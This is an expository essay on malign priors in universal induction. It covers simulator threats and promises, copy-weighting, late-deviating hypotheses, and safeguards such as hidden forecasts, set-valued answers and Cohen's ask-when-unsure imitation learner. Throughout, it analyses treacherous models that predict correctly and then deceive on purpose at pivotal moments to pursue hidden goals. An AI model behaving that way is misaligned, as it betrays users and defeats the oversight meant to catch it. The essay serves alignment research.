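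In the invented example, if the simulators can foresee that the agent will refuse, there is only one copy, and it keeps its 1,000 units. If they can foresee that it will comply, there are 1,000 copies, and 999 of them receive 2 units each, for a total of 1,998. An agent that valued every unit equally, simulated or not, would accept the offer even when choosing a policy in advance. It would give up 1,000 units for 1,998, which is a fair trade if the simulators deliver the rewards. If simulated units count for a tenth as much, the 1,998 units are worth only about 200, and the agent should refuse. Updateless reasoning protects an agent from a bad trade, but it doesn't determine how much a simulated reward is worth.

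The simulators must also be able to recognise the agent's policy. If they can't distinguish the agent from a thousand similar ones, most of which comply, they will keep running the simulations whether or not it refuses. The agent must also know that it will keep to the policy. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach another island and swims well, but knows that after jumping into the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure what it will do, it may never jump. He tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

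A commenter raised a more basic objection, asking how the agent would learn what decision it faces. To choose a policy, the agent must estimate how the simulators will respond to each one, and those estimates come from the prior. Harmful hypotheses don't look harmful to the agent because they are its beliefs about the world, and a suspicion that those beliefs were meant to harm it would be another belief. The commenter suggested leaving out simulations and considering an agent whose model of the world suddenly predicts that almost every available action leads to disaster. The agent can't ignore this prediction just because it would prefer not to be manipulated.

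The proponent of refusal replied that the agent should ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer, and argued that if the procedure ignored the simulators, the simulation would never have existed. This argument requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which describe what would be true if a given computation had a different result. The proponent admitted that nobody has formalised such a theory well enough to settle the question.

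Each side is partly right, because the effect of refusal depends on the agent's prior about the simulators. With the invented numbers, if the prior is that the simulators run the 999 copies only when they foresee compliance, a policy of refusal prevents the copies from being run. If the prior is that they run the copies regardless, refusal does not prevent them, so the values in the table apply again and the agent complies. Updateless reasoning is as vulnerable as causal reasoning to a prior corrupted in this second way. Foreseeable refusal works against real simulators who respond to incentives, provided that the agent's prior describes them correctly.

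### Broken promises and untested threats

Experience could correct a mistaken prior. The commenter who defended the 99.9% example doubted this, because no observation can change the relative probabilities of reality and a simulation that looks exactly like it. Wyeth answered that learning begins as soon as the two hypotheses predict different things, for instance when a promised reward fails to arrive.

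Suppose one hypothesis gives a 99% probability to a reward after the agent complies, while the ordinary hypothesis predicts none. Each time no reward appears, the first hypothesis loses a factor of 100 relative to the second, or about 6.6 bits. Kosoy told AXRP that simpler pointers might give the simulators a lead of 100 bits, but sixteen missing rewards would be enough to erase that lead.

Threats can last much longer, as Wyeth noted. If the hypothesis predicts that refusal leads to disaster, an agent that always complies never finds out whether this is true, and no amount of compliance counts as evidence against the hypothesis. The agent could test the threat by refusing once, but according to its own beliefs this would be a terrible gamble. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy, pointed out that simulators could prescribe an agent's entire behaviour by threatening it against any departure.

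Promises have their own advantage when the agent needs to comply only once. Kosoy's example is an AI that the simulators persuade to replace itself with one that serves them. When the reward doesn't arrive, the AI that would have given less weight to the hypothesis that predicted it no longer exists. A promise of reward in the distant future also goes untested for as long as a threat does.

### Which copy am I?

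The 99.9% figure came from counting copies equally. A universal agent with a reflective oracle weighs them by description length, which can give a very different answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's incubator example shows how. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, so nobody knows the colour of his beard.

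Every hypothesis includes the same program for the incubator and 1 bit for the coin. A hypothesis in which the coin lands heads needs another bit to say which man is the observer.

| Hypothesis | Extra bits | Probability in the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, only man | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Heads, black beard | 2 | 25% | 33% |
| Heads, white beard | 2 | 25% | 0% |

The two men in the heads world together get the same weight as the single man in the tails world. This agrees with the self-sampling assumption. The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers, and assigns tails a probability of one third in the dark and one half afterwards.

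Sharing weight this way limits what simulators can achieve by running more copies. Suppose the agent's ordinary world and the simulators' world have equally long programs. The ordinary world contains one copy of the agent, and the simulators' world contains 999. Pointing to one of the 999 takes about 10 more bits, so together they have as much weight as the single ordinary copy. The probability of being simulated is then 50% instead of 99.9%. Complying is worth 1 unit and refusing is worth 500.

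This calculation assumes that the pointer gets longer as the number of copies grows. If the pointer instead picks out one location from a fixed number of places in a huge universe, most of which contain no copies, each new copy adds to the total weight. Wei Dai's comparison in the previous section, where a trillion replicas far outweighed the original, assumed pointers that don't get longer. Under either assumption, the copies together can't have more weight than the program for the world that contains them.

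The copies may also have unequal weights, because a copy in a conspicuous place, such as the first room built or the hottest spot in the universe, may have a shorter pointer than the rest. Which places are conspicuous depends on the programming language, so these examples show only what follows from given pointer lengths.

Even with fixed lengths, the answer may depend on the agent's own choice. Return to the 1,000 copies, and suppose that all of them are in one world with equally long pointers. The simulators now run copies in proportion to how likely the agent is to comply, so that a compliance probability of $q$ produces $999q$ simulated copies. The odds of being simulated are then $999q$ to 1, and complying is the better choice when

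$$2 \times 999q > 1000,$$

which means when $q$ is above about 50.05%.

An agent that always complies is therefore right to think it is probably simulated and, given that belief, right to comply, while an agent that always refuses is right to think it isn't simulated and right to refuse. If $q$ is exactly at the threshold, the two choices are equally good and the agent may randomise. A reflective oracle can return any of these three answers, as it can for the committee that votes according to the published forecast.

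## Can a hypothesis that has always been right go wrong later?

Suppose a program prints the correct data for ten years and something else afterwards. During those ten years, it gives every observation the same probability as the true hypothesis does, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the true hypothesis began with a thousand times as much weight, it still has a thousand times as much after ten years.

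Past accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the true hypothesis to one that deviates from it later. The only reason to prefer it comes from the starting weights, which depend on how many bits it takes to describe the deviation.

### The price of a date

One way to build a late-deviating hypothesis is to take the true program and add an instruction to behave differently from step $n$ on. The instruction takes $c$ bits, and naming the step takes another $K(n)$ bits, the description length of the number $n$. The odds of this hypothesis against the truth are

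$$2^{-c-K(n)},$$

and they stay there until step $n$ arrives.

There is one such hypothesis for every $n$, so their combined odds matter more than the odds of any one of them. No program may be the beginning of another, so the values of $2^{-K(n)}$ for all $n$ add up to at most 1, and the combined odds are at most $2^{-c}$. If $c$ is 10, the true hypothesis outweighs the whole family by at least 1,024 to 1 at the start and at every later step.

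Laplace's rule of succession estimates probabilities from past frequencies. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, recalls Laplace's own example. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it wouldn't rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. The same rule gives only a 50% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years. It gives no chance that the sun will rise forever, because the daily chance of failure shrinks so slowly that its sum over all future days is infinite. By contrast, the chances of failure that universal induction assigns to a simple pattern have a finite sum, so it can assign a probability close to 1 that the pattern will never fail.

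### Why the risk gathers at simple dates

The predicted probability of an exception rises and falls over time. Hutter proves that after $n$ ones in a row, the universal predictor gives a zero a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, so a zero is more likely when $n$ is easy to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter compare 1,000,000 with 982,093. A number like 982,093, which has no obvious pattern, takes about 28 bits to describe. If "ten to the sixth" takes 12 bits in the chosen language, then a zero is about 65,000 times as likely after a million ones as after 982,093, though very unlikely in both cases.

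Hutter calls the simple values of $n$ magic numbers, and admits that it looks odd for a predictor to assign doom a higher probability on day $2^{20}$ than on a comparable random day. He defends this with examples. Engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, the number of cells in an early embryo goes through the powers of two, and the numbers of petals on some flowers follow the Fibonacci sequence. Nothing special happens on most simple dates, but the finite sum limits how often the predictor gives false alarms. People also rarely know $n$ exactly. An ornithologist who has lost count of the black ravens would have to average over many possible counts, which smooths out the peaks.

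A hypothesis that deviates late is sometimes the true one. A program that stores years as two digits counts correctly through 1999, then returns to 00 in 2000. A predictor that gave no weight to sudden changes could not have predicted this, so removing every late-deviating hypothesis from the mixture would make some forecasts worse.

However long a hypothesis has been right, some of the later steps at which it could go wrong have short descriptions. After a million steps, step $10^{100}$ is still to come, and it probably takes fewer bits to describe than step 982,093. A program can also deviate when some event first occurs, without counting steps. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to study AI systems that learn by imitating trusted people. For every hypothesis in the mixture, the paper constructs a twin that behaves identically until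 an event that has never happened before, and then pursues a given goal. The twin needs extra instructions to describe the event, the goal and how much success to aim for. Since every hypothesis has such a twin, a fixed share of the mixture predicts the new behaviour, and examples of the people behaving well don't reduce that share.

More data help only by including more of the simple events. Cohen and colleagues invite readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event in the most recent month of their lives with the simplest one in their second month. The recent event is harder to describe, but only slightly. They prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of time, however many more logarithms are taken. They see a similar problem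 in practice with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions however large their datasets are.

### When the deviating hypotheses are shorter than the truth

In the calculation above, the deviating program contained the true one, so it had to be longer. A program that produces the same early data without containing the true program could be shorter. In the invented table for the malign-prior argument, the simulating world's program was 130 bits shorter than the predicting world's, before adding the bits needed to specify when the simulators would intervene.

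The following model of this case is an illustration, not a published theorem. The mixture contains only the truth and one family of late-deviating hypotheses, whose descriptions are $d$ bits shorter than the truth's if the date of deviation is left out. The truth has weight 1, the hypothesis that deviates at step $n$ has weight $2^{d-K(n)}$, and the whole family has weight at most $2^d$. For simplicity, every hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty.

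Such a family looks as if it should ruin the forecasts, since it can outweigh the truth enormously. But every member that deviates later than today makes the same prediction as the truth today. Only the member that deviates today predicts otherwise, and it loses all its weight as soon as the true bit arrives. The truth has at least $1/(1+2^d)$ of the total weight at the start, so the mixture's total loss is at most

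$$\log_2(1+2^d) \text{ bits},$$

which is barely more than $d$ when $d$ is large. This is the general loss bound, minus the logarithm of the starting weight in Sterkenburg's version, applied to two families. Giving the true bit a probability below one half costs more than 1 bit, so the predictor can make about $d$ such errors at most.

The way the family uses up this allowance depends on how it divides its weight among the dates. Let $d = 10$ and let the family have its full weight of 1,024.

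| Dates on which some member deviates | Probability given to the deviation | Loss on each date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 bits |
| 3 | 90% each time | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 50% each time | 1 bit |
| 1,024, with equal weights | 0.1% at first, 50% on the last | 0.001 bits at first, 1 bit on the last |

The total loss is about 10 bits in every row. With a lead of 130 bits, the family could cause 130 forecasts of 50%, 39 wrong forecasts of 90%, 13 wrong forecasts of 99.9%, or one wrong forecast made with near certainty.

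A family of hypotheses that weights each possible deviation date by its description length can't push the forecast of a false deviation arbitrarily close to certainty. Suppose an instruction to double a number takes 5 bits. Then the hypothesis that deviates at step $2n$ has at least 1/32 of the weight of the one that deviates at step $n$. The later hypothesis still predicts correctly at step $n$, so the forecast probability of a deviation there can't exceed 97%. Simulators waiting for one important decision are more dangerous, because they might put nearly all their weight on a single date.

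### Counting errors and weighing them

The bound limits how many bits the predictor loses, but not when it loses them or how much the errors cost its user. Suppose an engineer uses daily forecasts to decide whether to open the spillway of a dam. A mistake wastes \$1,000 worth of water on an ordinary day but costs \$1 billion on the day of the worst flood. Ten forecasts of 50% on ordinary days lose 10 bits and cost at most \$10,000. One wrong forecast of 99.9% on the day of the flood also loses about 10 bits, but it costs at least 100,000 times as much.

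Hutter has a theorem about the losses from decisions, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, and someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, then a user of the mixture has a total expected loss of at most $2\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the truth's starting weight. To apply this to the dam, let 1 stand for \$1 billion. With $d=10$, $w$ is 1/1,025 and the bound is 13.9, so the theorem guarantees that the engineer's expected losses won't exceed \$13.9 billion, which is little help if the engineer can't afford one flood.

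A guarantee for the day of the flood would be more useful, but universal induction has hardly any guarantees about a particular time. For repeated tosses of a biased coin, the typical error after $n$ tosses is known to be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that the universal predictor covers too many kinds of process for useful statements about its accuracy at a given time.

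Hutter derived one bound for individual steps, which he calls weak. If the shortest program for the data has $K$ bits and the shortest program for the number $n$ has $K(n)$ bits, the predictor gives the wrong bit at step $n$ a probability of at most $2^{2K-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. For a 1,000-bit program, this bound is below 1 only when $K(n)$ is more than 2,000, so $n$ must have at least roughly 600 digits, compared with 18 for the age of the universe in seconds.

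The data already seen might be expected to help. Chernov and colleagues prove that after $n$ observations, the expected future loss is at most

$$K(\text{truth}\mid\text{data}) + K(n) \text{ bits},$$

up to a constant, where the first term is the length of the shortest program that reconstructs the truth from the data. In the earlier example of the repeated image, that term almost vanishes after one copy. It need not vanish when a late-deviating family competes with the truth. The data fit both equally well, so a program that starts from the data may still need many bits to pick out the true hypothesis. In the two-family model, the predictor can still lose about $d$ bits when the first deviation date arrives, whether that happens after a day or after a century.

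### Do loss bounds exclude hypotheses with goals?

The two readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* who disagreed about cut-off induction in 2025 also argued about this. The critic asked how anyone could know that the programs cut-off induction found had no goals of their own, and the proposer answered that the bounds on prediction error ensure they have none.

The critic thought that these bounds hold only in the long run or on average, and so are useless for excluding programs with goals. Such a program could wait any length of time before making a false prediction that served its goals. It could also make false predictions about actions that the user was unlikely to choose. The critic offered to pay perhaps \$400 for a post explaining how the bounds could exclude such programs.

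The proposer replied that the bound covers the predictor's total expected error over all the data. The critic, who already knew of a bound like this, answered that a program with goals can also be very accurate on average, and so stay well within the bound. The critic added that such a program can time its deliberate errors carefully to survive for a long time.

The proposer was right that the bound applies from the first prediction onward, not only in the long run, but the critic was right about the main question. The bound limits how far all the hypotheses together can mislead the predictor, but it doesn't rule out any of them. Each correct prediction leaves a program's odds relative to the truth unchanged, so a program that will go wrong later loses no weight before then. In the two-family model, a program 10 bits shorter than the truth, including the bits that specify when it departs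 from the truth, can make the predictor give 99.9% probability to a wrong outcome once, after any number of correct predictions.

The bound does prevent the same program from doing this again and again. A program that predicted the deviation with certainty is gone after one false prediction, and a program that predicted it with a probability of 99.9% loses a factor of 1,000. If a user can recover from each error, the allowance of $d$ bits may be a fair price for learning the truth. If the first error is fatal, the later correction comes too late. (A predictor that declines to answer when its leading hypotheses disagree could avoid some first errors, as the next section explains.)

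False predictions about actions not taken are harder to deal with because they go untested, like the threats in the previous section. If a program falsely predicts a bad result at one of two possible bridge sites, a city will build at the other. The program could mislead the city this way a thousand times without losing any weight. The allowance of $d$ bits doesn't limit these errors, because log loss counts only predictions with an observed outcome.

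### Do the pivotal moments run out?

In the post, Wyeth gives a reason to expect the danger from simulators to decline. A complete description of a simulated world in which the simulators intervene must specify when they do. The predictor can treat all these descriptions as one hypothesis, that it lives in a simulation with fixed laws and an unknown moment of intervention. Wyeth expects the simulators to choose pivotal moments, which matter to them and have short descriptions.

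Few moments can have short descriptions. Fewer than $2^k$ bit strings are shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than $2^k$ moments have a description that short. For $k=20$, that is about a million. A predictor that makes one forecast per second makes about three billion in a century, so fewer than one forecast in 3,000 falls on such a moment. Pivotal moments therefore become rare, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* concludes that the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes.

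Wyeth considers this step clear but doesn't think it answers the malign-prior argument. Description lengths grow very slowly with time, so the possibility of an intervention could influence the predictor for many years, especially around important moments. The theorem about unprecedented events supports this, since there is always a fairly simple moment still to come.

Pivotal moments are rare enough to be harmless most of the time, but their rarity also slows learning. The simulation hypothesis and the ordinary hypothesis predict the same data except at pivotal moments, so only those moments can help the predictor distinguish them. Suppose the simulation hypothesis gives a 10% chance of intervention at each pivotal moment. Every time nothing happens, it loses about 0.15 bits relative to the ordinary hypothesis, so losing a lead of 130 bits would take about 855 such moments. If they fall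 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the fortieth comes after about 1.5 billion years, and by then the simulation hypothesis has lost only about 6 bits.

Wei Dai, whose comparison of program lengths Wyeth quotes, doubted that the simulations would lose weight. The simulators can stop each simulation some time after intervening in it and use the computing power to start a new one from a copy of the predicting world in which they haven't intervened yet. Dai concluded that the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real world's, however long the predictor observes no intervention.

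This can hold for a long time, but not forever. Together, the simulations have at most the weight of the program for the simulators' world, and each one that includes an intervention takes a share of it. As the intervention dates pass, the share left for later interventions must shrink towards zero. The simulators can make this decline extremely slow by reusing the computing power to move more of their weight to later dates. Simulations with no interventions keep their weight, but they don't harm the forecasts because they predict the same data as the real world.

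### Rules that hold only for a while

A hypothesis that will fail later can still be useful until then. Chiang and Wyeth show that if a simpler hypothesis agrees with the true process over the first $n$ bits, the mixture's expected loss over those bits exceeds that of the true process by at most the simpler hypothesis's description length, up to a small constant. Suppose the simulating world from the invented table takes 1,370 bits to describe and its date of intervention takes another 20. Until that date, the mixture can lose at most about 1,390 bits more than the true process in expectation, although the true process takes 1,500 bits to describe. The bound for the whole sequence is still 1,500 bits, so the mixture may lose the other 110 bits when the date arrives.

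Some sequences divide into segments, each with its own rule. Computer scientists call such a rule a sleeping expert because it makes predictions only at certain times. Suppose the data from a traffic camera follow a 300-bit rule until the city rebuilds the road and a 200-bit rule afterwards, and naming the date of the change takes 30 bits. One program can combine both rules and the date in about 530 bits. The mixture's loss can therefore exceed the loss from using each rule in its own period by at most about 530 bits. This bound holds however badly the first rule would have predicted traffic on the rebuilt road, because the combined program has stopped using that rule by then.

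For ordinary universal induction, Chiang and Wyeth prove this only when the segments are independent, meaning that no rule uses data from before its own segment. With a reflective oracle, each rule can use all earlier data. The results differ because an ordinary hypothesis assigns probabilities to whole strings, and a rule that applies only to every second bit can't do that without also predicting the bits in between. A hypothesis with a reflective oracle forecasts the next bit after any history, so a program can easily switch from one rule to another.

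The reflective version also holds on every sequence, whether or not any of the rules is true. The predictor's loss is at most the sum of each rule's loss on its own segment, plus the description lengths of the rules and of the list of switching times, plus a constant. According to Chiang and Wyeth, the bound extends easily to infinitely many switches if a simple program generates the switching times. They haven't proved that ordinary universal induction lacks this property, but the ordinary predictor never becomes fully confident on the sequence with copied bits, which they take as a sign that it lacks it at least when there are infinitely many switches.

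Under these bounds, a real change in the world adds less loss than it might seem, because the added loss covers only the new rule and the date, and the predictor doesn't have to learn the old rule again if it returns. The bounds limit the total loss but not when it occurs. In the traffic example, the new rule and the date account for 230 bits, and the predictor may lose all of them in the first few days after the road reopens, when an accurate forecast could be most useful.

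## Which changes to the predictor would reduce these effects?

The loss bounds don't protect a user who can't tolerate a single bad forecast, so several researchers have proposed changing the predictor. Most of the proposals address only one of the effects described in the earlier sections.

### Hiding some of the forecasts

A forecast that nobody sees can't change the outcome, but it is also useless. As a compromise, Armstrong proposes hiding a small, random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known, and training the predictor only on those. The predictor then learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gives the same kind of forecast when people do read it.

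*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts this to a predictor that continues a sequence, as universal induction does. The history contains all past observations and forecasts. When a device erases a forecast before anyone has read it, it also adds an erasure signal to the history. The predictor always answers as if that signal had just arrived, although usually it hasn't. If nothing leaks out, an erased forecast does not affect the next observation, so the response function is flat and there is only one correct answer.

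Suppose the bank in the second section has a 20% chance of a run when depositors see no forecast. The predictor announces 20%, and it has no reason to prefer the 97% that minimised the loss in that section. But once the newspaper prints 20%, the actual probability falls to 15.8%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows that its premise is false. Armstrong uses the mismatch as a warning. The same predictor can also forecast without assuming an erasure, and if the two figures differ widely, the announcement itself may be changing the outcome.

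Training only on hidden forecasts slows learning, because the predictor ignores every outcome that follows a public forecast. Estimating a probability near one half to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 outcomes. A daily forecaster that learns from every outcome needs less than three years. If it hides one forecast in 100 and learns only from those, it needs about 274 years. Hiding one in ten cuts this to 27 years but leaves users without a forecast on a tenth of all days. The sequence version can waste less data because its history includes the public days too, but hypotheses can then again gain weight from outcomes they influenced.

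Leaks are also hard to prevent. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people whose answer is withheld will probably ask again in different words, and a public answer to the second question can influence the outcome used to score the first. A second predictor causes a similar problem. If two newspapers hide their own forecasts but read each other's, each predicts what will happen given the other's figure. If they announce the same figure, it must be a fixed point, which hiding the forecasts was meant to avoid. Rubi and Johannes also discuss forecasting what would happen if people read a simple stand-in forecast instead. With a stand-in of 50%, the answer for the bank would be 47.6%, and the only choice left is which stand-in to use.

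Late-deviating hypotheses may even be harder to rule out under this scheme. The predictor's answer describes what would follow an erasure, so on a public day, when nothing is erased, no outcome tests it. If the device hides one forecast in 100, a hypothesis can make 99 false forecasts on average before one counts against it.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Climate scientists forecast the temperature in 2100 separately for several levels of emissions, so governments can react to the forecast by choosing among those levels without making it wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when conditional forecasts like these succeed. Their main existence theorem assumes that we know only which variables can affect which. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist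 exactly when the condition (here, the level of emissions) separates the forecast from the outcome. In the basic case, this means the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and no hidden cause affects both the condition and the outcome.

One example has the same structure as the box that emits the less likely bit. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and many cases occur exactly when it doesn't impose distancing. No single probability is correct, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

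A forecaster who wants a good score may not give a correct forecast, even when one is available. Boeken and colleagues also prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, rewards correct conditional forecasts in every world of this kind. Suppose a hospital uses whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of recovery, and the true chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports these chances, the hospital chooses the first treatment and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for the first and still reports 25% for the second, the hospital chooses the second and the expected error falls to 0.19, because that treatment's outcome is easier to predict. Patients then receive the worse treatment, and the false forecast is never tested because the first treatment isn't used.

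Boeken and colleagues propose two changes. The user can pay the forecaster in proportion to the user's own benefit, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make recommending a worse treatment worthwhile. This requires knowing a minimum difference in value between the treatments. Alternatively, the user can subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that the forecaster no longer earns more for easy questions than for hard ones. This requires at least two outcomes for each treatment used. In the hospital example, it removes the reward for lying, but it penalizes lying only if the hospital sometimes tries both treatments.

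Universal induction doesn't choose forecasts for their scores, so it wouldn't give this false forecast to improve its record. But a hypothesis in the mixture might still contain the false 20%, and it would lose no weight as long as the hospital used the second treatment. Conditioning removes a hypothesis's influence on the outcome given the action, but not its influence on which action people take.

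### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them. He worries about the predictor choosing between several self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Whether the predictor announces 10%, 80% or 90%, the announced figure will be correct. By picking one, the predictor partly determines what happens to the company, on grounds that the founder never supplied. Requiring it to report all three would remove that choice.

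It takes some care to say when a set is correct. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the predictor announces the set $C$. Requiring only that $f(C)$ lie inside $C$ is too weak, because the full range from 0% to 100% always qualifies, and so do 10% alone and 90% alone. Heitzig instead requires

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

A reader may adopt any part $C'$ of the answer $C$ and act on it. Every result of doing so must lie in $C$, and $C$ must contain only such results. $C'$ may be empty, which represents getting no answer.

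The main theorem is that such sets always exist and that one of them is contained in all the others. Enlarging $C$ gives readers more parts to choose from, so the right-hand side can only grow. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest fixed point for any operation with this property, so the proof doesn't need continuity. If the forecast has no influence, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

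The smallest set can leave out self-fulfilling values. In the startup example, it runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated points up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. Heitzig therefore defines a second rule, which reports the smallest set that meets the requirement and also contains every self-fulfilling value and the probability of success if no answer is given (40% in this example). This rule gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, and after hearing it the founder has about a 41% chance of success.

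Both rules have a drawback, illustrated by the committee whose members vote yes with the published probability. Suppose answers must be intervals, the response to single figures is continuous and never decreasing, and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the figures within it would. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer then runs from the no-answer probability to the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach from there. If the committee would pass a proposal 40% of the time without a forecast, the answer is 0% to 40%, and if it would pass 60%, the answer is 60% to 100%. The predictor no longer chooses, but a modest error about the no-answer case can switch the answer from one range to the other. The second rule avoids this by answering 0% to 100%, which gives the newspaper's readers no information.

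The predictor also has to estimate the reaction to many sets it never announces, and it can check only its estimate for the announced set against outcomes. These estimates come from the mixture, so a hypothesis with enough weight could distort them.

### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

None of these proposals helps much against a hypothesis that has been right for years and is about to go wrong. Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) describes one that does, in which the predictor asks for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. The inner alignment problem is that a learning procedure may select a program with goals of its own.

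The details are in a paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. A program learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. Its hypotheses are models of that person, and it updates their weights only on actions the person actually chose. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and the models above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number fixed in advance.
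2. For each action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any kept model gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If one kept model gives left and right probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the program goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 30% and asks the demonstrator with probability 10%. If a model with a thousand times the true model's weight suddenly predicts an action that the demonstrator would never take, the program can't take that action as long as it keeps the true model, which gives the action zero probability. The program asks the demonstrator instead, and the deviating model loses its weight.

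A wrong model still has a little influence. If the demonstrator would go left or right with equal probability and a rival model assigns them probabilities of 40% and 60%, the program goes left 40% of the time, goes right 50% of the time, and asks the demonstrator to choose the other 10% of the time. Including the demonstrator's choices, right happens 55% of the time. In general, while the program keeps the true model and asks with probability $\theta$, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. This increase is harmless in a single step but can compound over many, so the guarantee also requires a limit on how often the program asks.

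Let $w$ be the true model's prior weight and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the program keeps the true model forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, and that the probabilities $\theta_t$ of asking at each step satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The program may never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. A further theorem shows that, on runs where the program keeps the true model, an event such as a disaster that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the program in charge. This holds even if the world never resets and one mistake can change everything afterwards. The theorem assumes that nothing in the world distinguishes the program's actions from the demonstrator's, and all the results assume that the demonstrator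 is among the models. Cohen considers this last assumption easier to satisfy here than for a predictor of the whole world, because the program can be bigger than the person it imitates.

The bound is very loose. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, not the number of questions. With two actions, $w=1/1000$ and $\alpha=1/100{,}000$, the bound is about $5\times10^{19}$, so the program could be certain to ask on that many steps, and it could ask even more often at lower probabilities. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound in effect grows as $1/w^4$. The program asked far less often than the bound allows in a toy experiment, where it imitated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs, it asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the requests, and no client ever quit.

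### How many questions would it ask?

Christiano asked in the comments whether any such rule could keep the number of questions manageable. He imagined $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, of which only one is right. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses give the same disastrous answer. On every other decision, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest. The user therefore always sees one hypothesis against all the others and can't tell whether that one is right. To be safe, the user has to ask every time, which takes $N$ questions, or one divided by the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

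An ordinary mixture makes errors instead of asking questions, but the number of errors is only the logarithm of the number of questions. Christiano guessed that the prior weight of a correct model of a person is below $2^{-10^{14}}$. The number of questions would then have about 30 trillion digits.

Cohen conceded that the dependence is at least this bad in the worst case, and that his proven bound is worse still. He didn't think the worst case was realistic, because most models that start with more weight than the truth are simply wrong and will mispredict something as ordinary as the next paragraph of text. As long as at least half of them fail at each step, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm. The competitors that survive are treacherous models, which can predict correctly but err on purpose. At that stage the truth's *posterior* weight is about the weight of correct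 models divided by the weight of treacherous ones, which may be far larger than $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen also expected treacherous models to err at the same important moments, so that one question would often remove many of them.

Kosoy turned this into a simpler algorithm for hypotheses that predict a 0 or a 1 with certainty. Its user must know in advance a lower bound $\delta$ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses. The predictor discards every hypothesis that has a prior weight below $\delta$ or has ever been wrong, then adds up the prior weight behind each answer. It gives an answer if that answer leads by more than $\varepsilon$ or if all the remaining hypotheses predict it, and otherwise it asks. Malign hypotheses can't supply a lead of more than $\varepsilon$, so a larger lead means that the benign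 hypotheses favour the same answer.

While much more than $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains, the predictor asks only when the sides are nearly equal, so each question removes about half the weight. After that a question may remove only one hypothesis, but at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ of them are left. The total is roughly

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is $2^{-1000}$ and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-990}$, that makes about 2,000 questions instead of $2^{1000}$. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-900}$, it makes about $10^{30}$.

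Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for deterministic hypotheses, and guessed that the second term would be squared for hypotheses that involve chance. But he gave a significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. He argued that if a model is a trillion bits long, it would be unsurprising for the honest version to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was the opposite, because a treacherous model must work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so removing the second part should leave a shorter model. Christiano answered that a part can take more bits to write down than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. Neither persuaded the other, and the dispute depends on the same comparison of program lengths as the malign-prior argument.

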